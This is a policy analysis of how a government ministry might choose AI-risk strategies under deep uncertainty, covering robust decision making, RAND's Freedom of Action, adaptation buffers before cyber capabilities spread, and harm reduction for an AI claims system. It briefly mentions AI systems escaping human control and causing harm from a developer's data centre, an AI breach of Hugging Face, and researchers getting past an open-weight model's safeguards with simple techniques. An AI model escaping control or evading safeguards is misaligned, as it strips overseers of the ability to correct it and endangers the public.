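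*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it "under the widest set of circumstances". If the ministry will accept any score of 50 or more, the halt-ready plan and halting now both pass in all three futures, resilience passes in two, and waiting passes in one. The ministry then needs another reason to choose between the two that always pass, and might prefer the halt-ready plan because it scores much higher in the slow future.

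The result depends heavily on the ministry's threshold. At 55, only halting now passes everywhere. At 60, no plan does, and resilience and the halt-ready plan tie with two passes each. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small a regret must be to count as small, so decision-makers presumably have to set their own standard. The ministry should set its threshold before it sees the scores, or officials will be tempted to pick a threshold that favours the plan they already wanted.

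### How far apart the advisers can be

As with the reservoir, the ministry can work out which probabilities would make each plan the best choice. Suppose everyone agrees that the slow future is 2.8 times as likely as the correctable one, as it is when their probabilities are 70% and 25%, and disagrees only about how likely the irreversible future is. Resilience then has the highest expected value if the irreversible future's probability is below about 18%. The halt-ready plan is best between 18% and 69%, and halting now is best above 69%.

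Advisers who estimate 5% and 15% can therefore both support resilience. Even advisers as far apart as 25% and 60% can both support the halt-ready plan. The ministry needs to question its advisers further only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The choice between resilience and waiting is more sensitive to the probabilities. If the irreversible future stays at 5%, waiting scores the same as resilience once the correctable future falls from 25% to 20%, and better below that. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within five percentage points. But a ministry would lose 10 points by building resilience if the slow future arrives, compared with 35 by waiting if the correctable future arrives. This is a reason to build resilience even for someone who can't say which future is coming.

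The advisers may dispute the scores as well as the probabilities. The halt-ready plan's score of 50 in the irreversible future assumes that the means of halting works. If it fails, the score drops to 10 and the plan's largest regret rises from 20 to 50. Minimax regret then favours halting now, which has a largest regret of 45, provided that today's systems are still easy enough to stop. Whether any halt would work against a superintelligence is discussed later.

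If the halt doesn't work, the plan is also worse than resilience alone, because it scores lower in the slow and correctable futures and no higher in the irreversible one. For an adviser who puts the irreversible future at 30%, paying for the ability to halt raises expected value only if the halt has more than a 51% chance of working. The ministry could therefore learn more from testing the halt realistically than from arguing about dates for another year.

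### What goes on the list

All of these results depend on which plans the ministry lists. Suppose someone adds a fifth plan, dismantling every large data centre at once, and it scores 10, 10 and 100. It would be a very poor choice under any of the rules so far. But it raises the best score in the irreversible future from 60 to 100, so the halt-ready plan's regret there rises from 10 to 50. The largest regret from halting now is still 45. Adding a plan that nobody would choose therefore changes the minimax regret choice from the halt-ready plan to halting now.

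Robust decision making (RDM) studies usually judge a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan on the list in a given future. Adding a plan to the list can therefore change how the others rank, even if the new plan isn't chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to the spoiler effect in elections, where a losing candidate changes which of the others wins. They think RDM studies should use a fixed threshold instead, because a plan that needs to score 50 passes or fails whatever else is on the list. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If every plan led to a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable, every plan would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

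The argument for comparing plans by regret is that officials want a choice that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives they had. Anyone who has to face a public inquiry has reason to care about this, but Mogensen and Thorstad give it much less weight than the spoiler effect. They seem right for decisions about irreversible harm, and the ministry could still report regret alongside the fixed threshold.

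They also use voting to explain why a plan should be good enough in many cases rather than the best in many. In this analogy, each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a mixed climate policy and 40% prefer a tax, the mixed policy wins. But if someone splits the mixed policy into two versions with different subsidies, and its supporters divide equally, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version would also vote for the other. This matters for planning because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

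#### Counting futures

The list of futures causes a similar problem. The irreversible future covers at least three disasters: loss of control over AI, a permanent seizure of power and an engineered disease. If the analysts list these separately and give each the original scores, the ministry has five futures instead of three. With three futures and a threshold of 60, resilience and the halt-ready plan each pass in two, and halting now passes in one. With five futures, the first two plans still pass in two, but halting now passes in three and becomes the most robust plan, although only the list has changed.

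Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper objection. Counting futures weights them equally, which looks very much like treating them as equally probable. But RDM's supporters turned to it because they thought nobody could justify a single set of probabilities.

One possible reply is to count sets of probabilities instead of futures. The evidence might support any probability from 5% to 30% for the irreversible future without making any one figure correct. The share of that range in which a plan does well would then not be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. They also accept that the reply doesn't work for counting futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

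The objection is weaker when a plan passes in every future on the list. The halt-ready plan scores at least 50 in all three, so splitting any of them into similar parts would not change the result. The ministry has to decide which failures matter more only when no plan passes in every future. That is a judgement about likelihood or value, and the ministry should say so openly. Even a plan that passes in every listed future can fail in one that nobody listed, which is why RDM studies end with a search for counterexamples among the futures left out.

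#### Who frames the question

Helgeson thinks that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of a decision's difficulty lies in structuring it. He is broadly sympathetic to RDM because its practitioners take this work seriously, while decision theorists usually assume that someone has already filled in the decision table. But he raises the objection that scenario discovery favours the plan it starts with. In the California study, the analysts defined the groups of futures by where the state's preferred plan failed. Another plan might fail for different reasons, and its failures could be scattered through futures the analysts had labelled as fine.

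The ministry can respond by repeating the exercise with a different plan at the centre each time. It may find that permanent mistakes are the main danger if it starts from resilience, but that the plan fails when other countries carry on if it starts from halting now. Helgeson notes that this approach conflicts with the usual view in decision theory that people should settle on one description of a problem before they solve it. Having several descriptions is probably an advantage for a ministry with the time and staff to produce them.

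Small technical choices can change which plans an analysis favours. Helgeson describes a study by Quinn and colleagues of four connected reservoirs on the Red River in Vietnam, which generate electricity, water farms and protect Hanoi from floods. In one version, they judged each way of operating the reservoirs by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulated trials. They found that subtle changes in the set-up of the problem could produce significantly different shortlists. An outside reviewer of the ministry's analysis should therefore ask to see the results of at least one other reasonable set-up.

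#### Whether the method works

There is very little direct evidence that robust decision making (RDM) leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is recent and that its results will take decades to appear. Studies have examined how officials use and perceive it, but not whether it left their cities or countries better off in the long run. The failures of older methods don't favour RDM in particular, since they would support many other alternatives equally well.

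*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, examines how to understand methods like this. They might define what makes a decision right, or they might be working procedures that help an institution decide well in practice. The ministry needs only the second, more modest claim, because it can use RDM to find out which assumptions its plan depends on without accepting that a robust plan is always the right one.

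### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for the United States that is meant to hold up however AI develops. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*), RAND thinks so much about the next phase of AI is unknown that the country should spend money now to preserve its choices. RAND calls this "Freedom of Action".

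The strategy has four parts. The government would support an "ecosystem" in which people and AI can live together, with investment in safety, tools that preserve human control, and ways of sharing the benefits. It would build a security system that can monitor advanced AI and the computers behind it, at home and abroad, and verify compliance with any future agreement. It would overhaul the national security agencies. Finally, it would help citizens, firms and officials respond, partly through emergency plans.

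RAND also describes seven simpler strategies that the country might need to adopt later. The last column below is based on Clark's account of what would make each more or less attractive.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China | Rivals can cooperate, and people can coexist with the result |
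| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, release AI in phases and prepare to absorb incidents | People can coexist with advanced AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | Countries can agree on restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Force or controls can stop other countries' AI |
| Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sustaining settlements | AI-enabled threats can't reach all of them |
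| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to produce safety | The danger is still distant |

The choice among them depends on five uncertainties: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one actor can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad. Clark mentions no simulations behind the strategy, but the five uncertainties are a good start for an RDM analysis. If each has two possible answers, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, though some are implausible. For example, if AI spreads so easily that nobody can gain a decisive lead, suppressing it will probably be difficult too.

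In four of the 32 combinations, coexistence, restraint and suppression are all impossible, which leaves only the scattered settlements. The government could ask what would warn it that things were moving towards this situation, in which almost every strategy fails. The chance of ending up there isn't necessarily one in eight, because the combinations needn't be equally likely.

The same exercise helps to rank the four parts of Freedom of Action. Spending on living alongside AI is worthwhile if coexistence is possible, but much less useful if it isn't. The ability to see who has large computers and to verify agreements is useful more widely, because Co-Development and Moratorium both need it to catch cheating and Deterrence needs it to find targets. If the United States could afford only one part at first, this reasoning would favour monitoring and verification.

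Clark's main conclusion is that preserving options will be very expensive. He thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes, headlights or seatbelts.

#### The Rideout strategy

RAND researchers had been working towards this for some time. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six model strategies and proposes several "no-regret steps" to begin with. Strictly speaking, a plan has no regret only if it is the best available in every future, and none of the ministry's four plans meets that standard. People usually use the phrase to mean that a step is cheap and helps in most futures. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs both an ecosystem for coexistence and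 a global security system stable enough to let people build that ecosystem. The first two parts of Freedom of Action closely resemble these two proposals.

In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed a narrower plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their plan draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Without trying to win the race or slow it down, the United States would make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Attacking the United States would then achieve less.

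In the ministry's table, Rideout is closest to building resilience. It should do well if AI advances slowly, or if AI advances quickly but rivals can recover from each other's attacks. It is weaker if the danger comes from a country's own AI systems, because defences against a foreign military would do little to stop them and the strategy does not change the pace of development. It would also do badly if the first country to reach AGI gained a decisive advantage.

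RAND has argued elsewhere that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily, and that a nation's survival may come to depend on its ability to recover from disruption. This fits the correctable future, where resilience scores higher than any other plan. It doesn't apply to harms that allow no recovery, where resilience scores only 10 points in the ministry's table.

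### Whether keeping options open is itself a bet

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. We can calculate its upper limit from the table. If the ministry could find out which future it was in before committing itself, it would wait in the slow future, build resilience in the correctable one and halt in the irreversible one, scoring 100, 75 and 60. With probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the average is 91.75, compared with 82.25 for the best plan it could choose today. Keeping every option open is worth up to the difference, 9.5 points. If doing so would lose the ministry more than 9.5 points, it should commit to resilience now.

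This calculation assumes that the ministry finds out in time. Suppose that in the irreversible future the warning comes too late, so the uncommitted ministry scores 0 there, as if it had waited. For an adviser who gives that future a 5% chance, the average falls to 88.75, and keeping options open is still worth 6.5 points. But for an adviser who gives it a 30% chance, the average is about 65, which is less than the 69 from choosing the halt-ready plan today. Keeping options open therefore relies on a usable warning, and it is a poor choice for advisers who think a future without one is fairly likely.

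Some plans also stop being available over time, and some can't be adopted after others. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a global moratorium, and a strategy in which one country or alliance gets decisively ahead. It treats switching from the moratorium to the third strategy as infeasible. It also finds that the best choice depends on how much time is left. With more than twenty years, cooperative development may work well. If time is short and making AI do what people intend is moderately difficult, the other two look better. A government that waits to find out how much time it has may therefore lose the option of cooperative development.

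Keeping one option open can also damage another. A country that wants to be able to dominate AI has to keep building it quickly, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same and makes a moratorium harder to agree on. If it prepares to destroy its rivals' AI programmes, they have less reason to join it in a consortium. Freedom of Action can't preserve all seven strategies equally, so whoever carries it out will have to decide which ones to give up.

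An option to stop can even make matters worse if it fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises a deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The two countries would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030, just before AI research began to speed itself up uncontrollably, but would keep building computers. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought accepts that the extra computing power could help make AI safer. But if the deal collapsed in 2040, AI research would restart with about 10,000 times as much computing power as when the pause began, and could speed up much faster than it would have without the pause.

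The ministry's halt-ready plan could have the same weakness. If the halt stops companies from training new models but lets them keep buying chips, each month it lasts gives people more time to prepare but also makes it more dangerous if the halt breaks down. A test of the halt should therefore cover how it would end as well as how quickly the government could start it.

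## Using the time before a dangerous capability spreads

A government that can't halt AI development may still have some time to prepare. The first system with a dangerous capability is usually expensive, and its developer decides who may use it, so criminals get something similar only later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

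The buffer exists because two costs move in opposite directions. The best model in the world costs more to build each year, since developers keep using more computing power. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, as it did with GPT-3. The cost of using it falls too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone could download five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, the older model cost $12.50 per task and the newer one $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

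A rule that covers only the most advanced models can concentrate on a few very large data centres. A rule against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, has to cover more people and more computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Restrictions on a fixed ability can therefore delay its spread but not prevent it.

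### The arithmetic of a buffer

Suppose the ministry gets a clear warning that AI will soon be able to break into hospital networks without expert help. The ability will be widely available 15 months later, but replacing the vulnerable equipment takes 24 months. Even if work starts on the day of the warning, the hospitals will be exposed for nine months.

The ministry can close the gap by getting the warning earlier, slowing the spread or speeding up the defence.

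| Change | Warning | Defence ready | Ability widespread | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 24 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| Warning comes nine months earlier | Month −9 | Month 15 | Month 15 | None |
| Spread takes nine months longer | Month 0 | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Defence takes nine months less | Month 0 | Month 15 | Month 15 | None |
| Three months from each | Month −3 | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |

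The last row is often the most realistic, because the first few months are usually the easiest to find. A developer might share its test results with the government a little before release, or delay a release by a few months, and the ministry might skip one round of competitive bidding. Saving nine months on the equipment alone could mean paying several suppliers to do the same job.

Earlier warnings are also less certain. If the ministry acts nine months sooner on weaker evidence, it will sometimes replace equipment that nobody was going to attack. Toner thinks better evidence is possible for particular abilities, and gives the example of trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.

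Delays in approval use up the buffer just as fast as delays in building work. If ministers take six months to approve the money, the shortfall rises from nine months to 15. The order of the work matters too. If the ministry re-equips 200 hospitals at a steady rate, 125 will be ready at month 15 and 75 won't. It can leave until last the hospitals that could most easily run on paper for a week.

The shortfall gets much worse when threats arrive close together. Suppose warnings of three dangerous abilities come at months 0, 3 and 6, and each ability spreads 15 months after its warning. Each also needs 24 months of work from the same team of engineers. Working on them one at a time, the team finishes at months 24, 48 and 72, which is 9, 30 and 51 months after the abilities have spread. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances fast enough to produce several new kinds of misuse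 within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

### How long the buffer is now

The best available measure of how quickly dangerous capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or monitor how they are used. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the strongest open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

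In July, AISI estimated that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it rests on fewer exercises. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from four months earlier.

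It isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking, since AISI and Barry used different tests. Estimates from tests of general ability also differ. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, while *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Tuning models to the public tests may explain part of that difference. A downloadable model may also need expensive hardware at first, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the leading systems within a year.

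The hospitals' defence takes 24 months to put in place. If the dangerous capability spreads six or seven months after the first model has it, a warning that arrives with that model comes 17 or 18 months too late. To close that gap through earlier warning alone, the ministry would have to start work about a year and a half before any such model existed, based on a forecast. That would be risky, given how far forecasters underestimated AI's hacking scores for 2025.

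The lag also doesn't apply to improvements to models that have already spread. Toner points out that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes these models much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer.

### Glasswing and the head start of 2026

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model in AISI's incident, could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model only to selected defenders, about 50 partners at first, to let them repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

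The head start lasted less than five months. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found the safeguards of earlier open-weight models easy to get past.

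How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview depends on the measure. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) describes one test of building attacks in which GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview 56 times. On Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 is level with the best models of early 2026, which were weaker than Mythos Preview. A ministry worried about one kind of attack should measure the lag for that kind, because an average can make it look as if the ministry has more time than it does.

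#### What defenders did with the time

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. They were finding flaws so quickly that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair them.

Anthropic publishes figures for the part of this work that covers open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) gives those for November.

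| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Each month, maintainers patched about 100 flaws while about 650 new reports came in. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped. Many of the reports may be recent, in which case the rate could improve.

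VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher count of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Both numbers come from Anthropic's records, but most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer, and KIberblick explains that the 217 leaves out patches that maintainers published without Anthropic marking the flaw as fixed. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has some reason to play down a rival source. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products, so outsiders can't tell how much Glasswing achieved overall. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects to having to trust the company's own account, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests partly support him on the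 second point, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in the same month.

Much of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic says that 94.2% of findings were genuine, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had examined, about 17% of the total, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. The maintainers of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine, by VulnCheck's count. In another comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, and the maintainers agreed with that rating for about half. Somebody has to read every report, and in October the curl project began sending all but the serious ones to a public list because there were so many.

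KIberblick runs a much smaller search, in which people verify each flaw before they report it. Projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The publication has an interest in reporting a high rate, and a search of that size might attract more willing maintainers. Still, the result suggests that some of the money spent on finding flaws would do more good if it paid people to confirm and repair them. A free scan that gave the ministry's hospitals 5,000 warnings but no engineers to act on them would barely change when the defence is ready.

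#### Whether attackers used the flaws

About twice as many security flaws were published in 2026 as in 2025. VulnCheck counted 93,450 by 9 November, and Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the total above 100,000 by the middle of the month. It put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before, so the number of exploited flaws also about doubled, to some 1,400 in the year.

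Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, compared with about six at the general rate of exploitation. VulnCheck treats the low number as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Some of the difference may also be luck, because the numbers are so small.

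Blanco reports a similar argument about GLM-5.3 from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is only mild evidence against the worst fears, because attackers seldom announce which tools they use and a month is little time to plan a major attack.

The clearest example of a very short buffer is an emergency in October involving PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Researchers who audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites in case attackers moved before the fixes were in place, according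 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days later, attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

Here the buffer lasted days, and most defenders seem to have managed because the fix was a software update and a website can restrict access for an afternoon. Hospitals and power stations have fewer options because they often run equipment that they can't update without taking it out of service.

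Even quick repairs carry a risk, since a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes before sending them to users. GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes into working attacks on all six versions released between mid-September and late October, for about $1,000 each and in under two days. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Each attack on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate flaw that Mozilla has since repaired, so the same method should now be harder to use. But Ament and colleagues doubt that even the weekly updates both browsers already receive are fast enough, and a hospital that installs updates once a month leaves unused much of the time it has before this capability spreads.

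### Restricting access or building defences

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Terrorists who could use AI to engineer a disease or disable a power grid might do damage that once required a great power. Even rival states share an interest in preventing this, as they did in securing nuclear material. The paper proposes three safeguards. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they track uranium. Developers would guard the weights of their best models against theft. Companies that offer AI to the public would detect and refuse dangerous requests, as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

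This approach is appealing partly because a few companies and governments could do most of the work. Waiting to adapt also seems reckless if one successful attack could kill millions of people. Chips still matter after a model's weights leak, because a group with one computer can run far fewer copies of the model than a state can.

Toner accepts that the threat is real and that society isn't ready for it, but she objects to preventing access indefinitely. Chip tracking can limit who builds a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is useless against someone who needs only eight in a basement. She supports delays that give defenders time, including the usual practice of keeping the newest models private. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want little more than a delay of a year or two, but argue as if they wanted to prevent access permanently.

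In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions fail all at once, and the damage is worse in a society that relied on them and built no other defences. To enforce the restrictions, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and control who may use even closed models. These powers would restrict companies for harm that other people might do, and would probably grow with each new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the United States once limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

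They also point out that automated tools have beaten people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download those tools, and defenders gained from them because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers need strong tools as much as a few chosen companies do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports, for example, that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's AI. The same article quotes a critic who replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

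Events in 2026 support both sides on different points. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan were right that restriction would gain only months. Z.ai's two-week delay would have covered about a twentieth of the hospitals' nine-month shortfall, and Anthropic's restricted release gained under five months. But those months mattered, and the thousands of unpatched flaws show that giving defenders the best tools doesn't automatically produce resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they blame governments for neglecting resilience. In their view, governments neglect it because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order.

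The ministry's choice depends mostly on how long the defence takes. If engineers can repair a system in two weeks, another three months of restriction adds little. If the work takes 24 months, restriction alone can't cover it at the present lag, but three more months could protect another 25 of the 200 hospitals before the ability spreads. The ministry has reason to support such a delay if it spends the three months installing equipment. The American government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, so for now it can't delay the open-weight releases that usually end the buffer.

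### Why the buffer does not cover AI takeover

Toner limits her argument to misuse, in which people use AI as a tool to do harm. Societies have long experience of new tools reaching bad people and have usually adapted. Societies have no experience of machines more capable than humans, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against those.

There is a buffer before a dangerous capability spreads because a tool for attacking hospitals, for example, does little harm while only its developer has it. But an AI system that escapes human control could do its harm from the developer's data centre, before anyone else has a copy. On the hospital example's timeline, the danger would then start at month 0, and slowing the spread to month 24 or month 240 would make no difference. Only an earlier warning or a faster defence would help, and the warning would have to come before the developer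 finished the system.

Restrictions are more promising against this danger than against misuse, because they would apply to the most advanced systems, which still need huge clusters of chips that governments can find. Toner thinks export controls and ways of verifying agreements between the United States and China could be useful here. Such restrictions would have to limit development itself, which again raises the question of whether to halt it.

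## Reducing harm from behaviour nobody foresaw

A government that learns AI can break into hospital networks knows what to repair, but many failures will come without such a warning because testers mostly find the faults they think to look for. A country can still limit the damage, since some remedies work whatever went wrong. For example, an election authority can rerun a corrupted vote without having predicted how anyone would corrupt it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections.

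### From a new capability to lasting damage

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows (impact). Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy reduces the damage that follows.

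Suppose the ministry funds an agency that decides 10,000 disability claims a week. (The agency's figures are all invented.) The agency used to employ 500 case officers, who each decided 20 claims a week. An AI system now decides the claims, and 100 officers remain. The supplier then replaces the system with a successor that scores better in tests but treats a gap in someone's medical records as a sign of recovery. The new system wrongly refuses 200 people a week, many of them patients whose local clinic has closed.

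| Step | What happens at the agency | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The supplier's AI builds a successor that misreads gaps in records | More testing by the supplier |
| Diffusion | The agency installs the successor | A trial in one region first |
| Use | The successor decides claims alone | Avoidance: a law that only people may refuse a claim |
| Initial harm | 200 eligible people a week receive a refusal | Defence: an officer checks each refusal before it goes out |
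| Impact | Some fall behind on rent or stop buying medicine | Remedy: emergency payments, quick appeals and back pay |

Some agencies already avoid using AI for decisions. Professional Services Review (2025), an Australian body that examines suspected misconduct by health practitioners, considers the risk too high and uses AI only for internal communications. Doing the same would cost a larger agency more. If the disability agency refuses 30% of claims, it would need 150 officers to decide 3,000 refusals a week. At £50,000 each, they would cost £7.5 million a year.

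A cheaper defence is to have the remaining 100 officers approve every decision the AI makes. But each officer would then have about 22 minutes per claim, based on 100 claims in a 37-hour week, down from nearly two hours. Bernardi and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine, and officers in a hurry are especially likely to defer. The agency could then report that a person had approved every decision even though claims were still being wrongly refused.

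Penalties are harder to assign to a single stage of harm reduction. A court fines a supplier after the harm, but the fine mainly helps prevent future harm, because other suppliers will take more care if they expect to be fined too.

### Finding a fault that nobody was looking for

Bernardi and colleagues recommend adapting through a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, then carrying them out and measuring whether they work. The agency can't forecast the problem with medical records, so it has to rely on noticing that something has changed.

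One way to detect a new fault is to have the 100 officers decide 2,000 of the week's claims, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's answers. Suppose they normally disagree with the AI on 10% of these claims, or 200 a week. Chance typically moves that number by about 13 in either direction. If the new fault raises disagreement to 12%, the count rises to about 240, which is enough to justify an investigation after one week, though by then the agency will have wrongly refused 200 people.

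If the officers checked only 200 claims a week, the agency would need ten weeks to gather the same evidence, and would wrongly refuse about 2,000 people in the meantime. Neither sample size requires anyone to guess what the fault might be. The larger sample also keeps the officers in practice at deciding claims, which they will need to do if the agency has to stop using the AI.

The third step is easy to neglect. After the agency goes back to the previous system, it should check that disagreement returns to 10%. If it stays at 12%, either the agency has treated the wrong cause or there was a second fault.

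Countries can know about a danger and its remedy for a long time without acting. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after they understood its effects. Such delays are common when too few people understand the response, institutions lack the money or skill to carry it out, or countries fail to coordinate. Road safety also improved slowly, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that deaths began to fall only around 1970. A society that needs decades to adapt to a danger won't keep up with a supplier that replaces its AI model every few months.

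### Measures that need no forecast

The agency can prepare for a failure without knowing its cause, just as a household can save money without knowing whether it will face a broken boiler or a lost job.

| Measure | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | 100 practised officers can decide 2,000 claims a week without AI | £5 million a year |
| Provisional payments | People have some money while they wait for a decision | £2.4 million in overpayments during a four-week stoppage |
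| Separated systems | Existing payments continue when new claims stop | Duplicate equipment and slower data sharing |
| Backups | The agency can restore its records and the previous AI system | Storage, licences and regular practice at restoring them |
| Limits on permissions | The AI can't delete records or change bank details | People have to do those jobs |
| Income insurance | Workers receive part of their lost wages, whatever the reason | About £90 per worker in an ordinary year |
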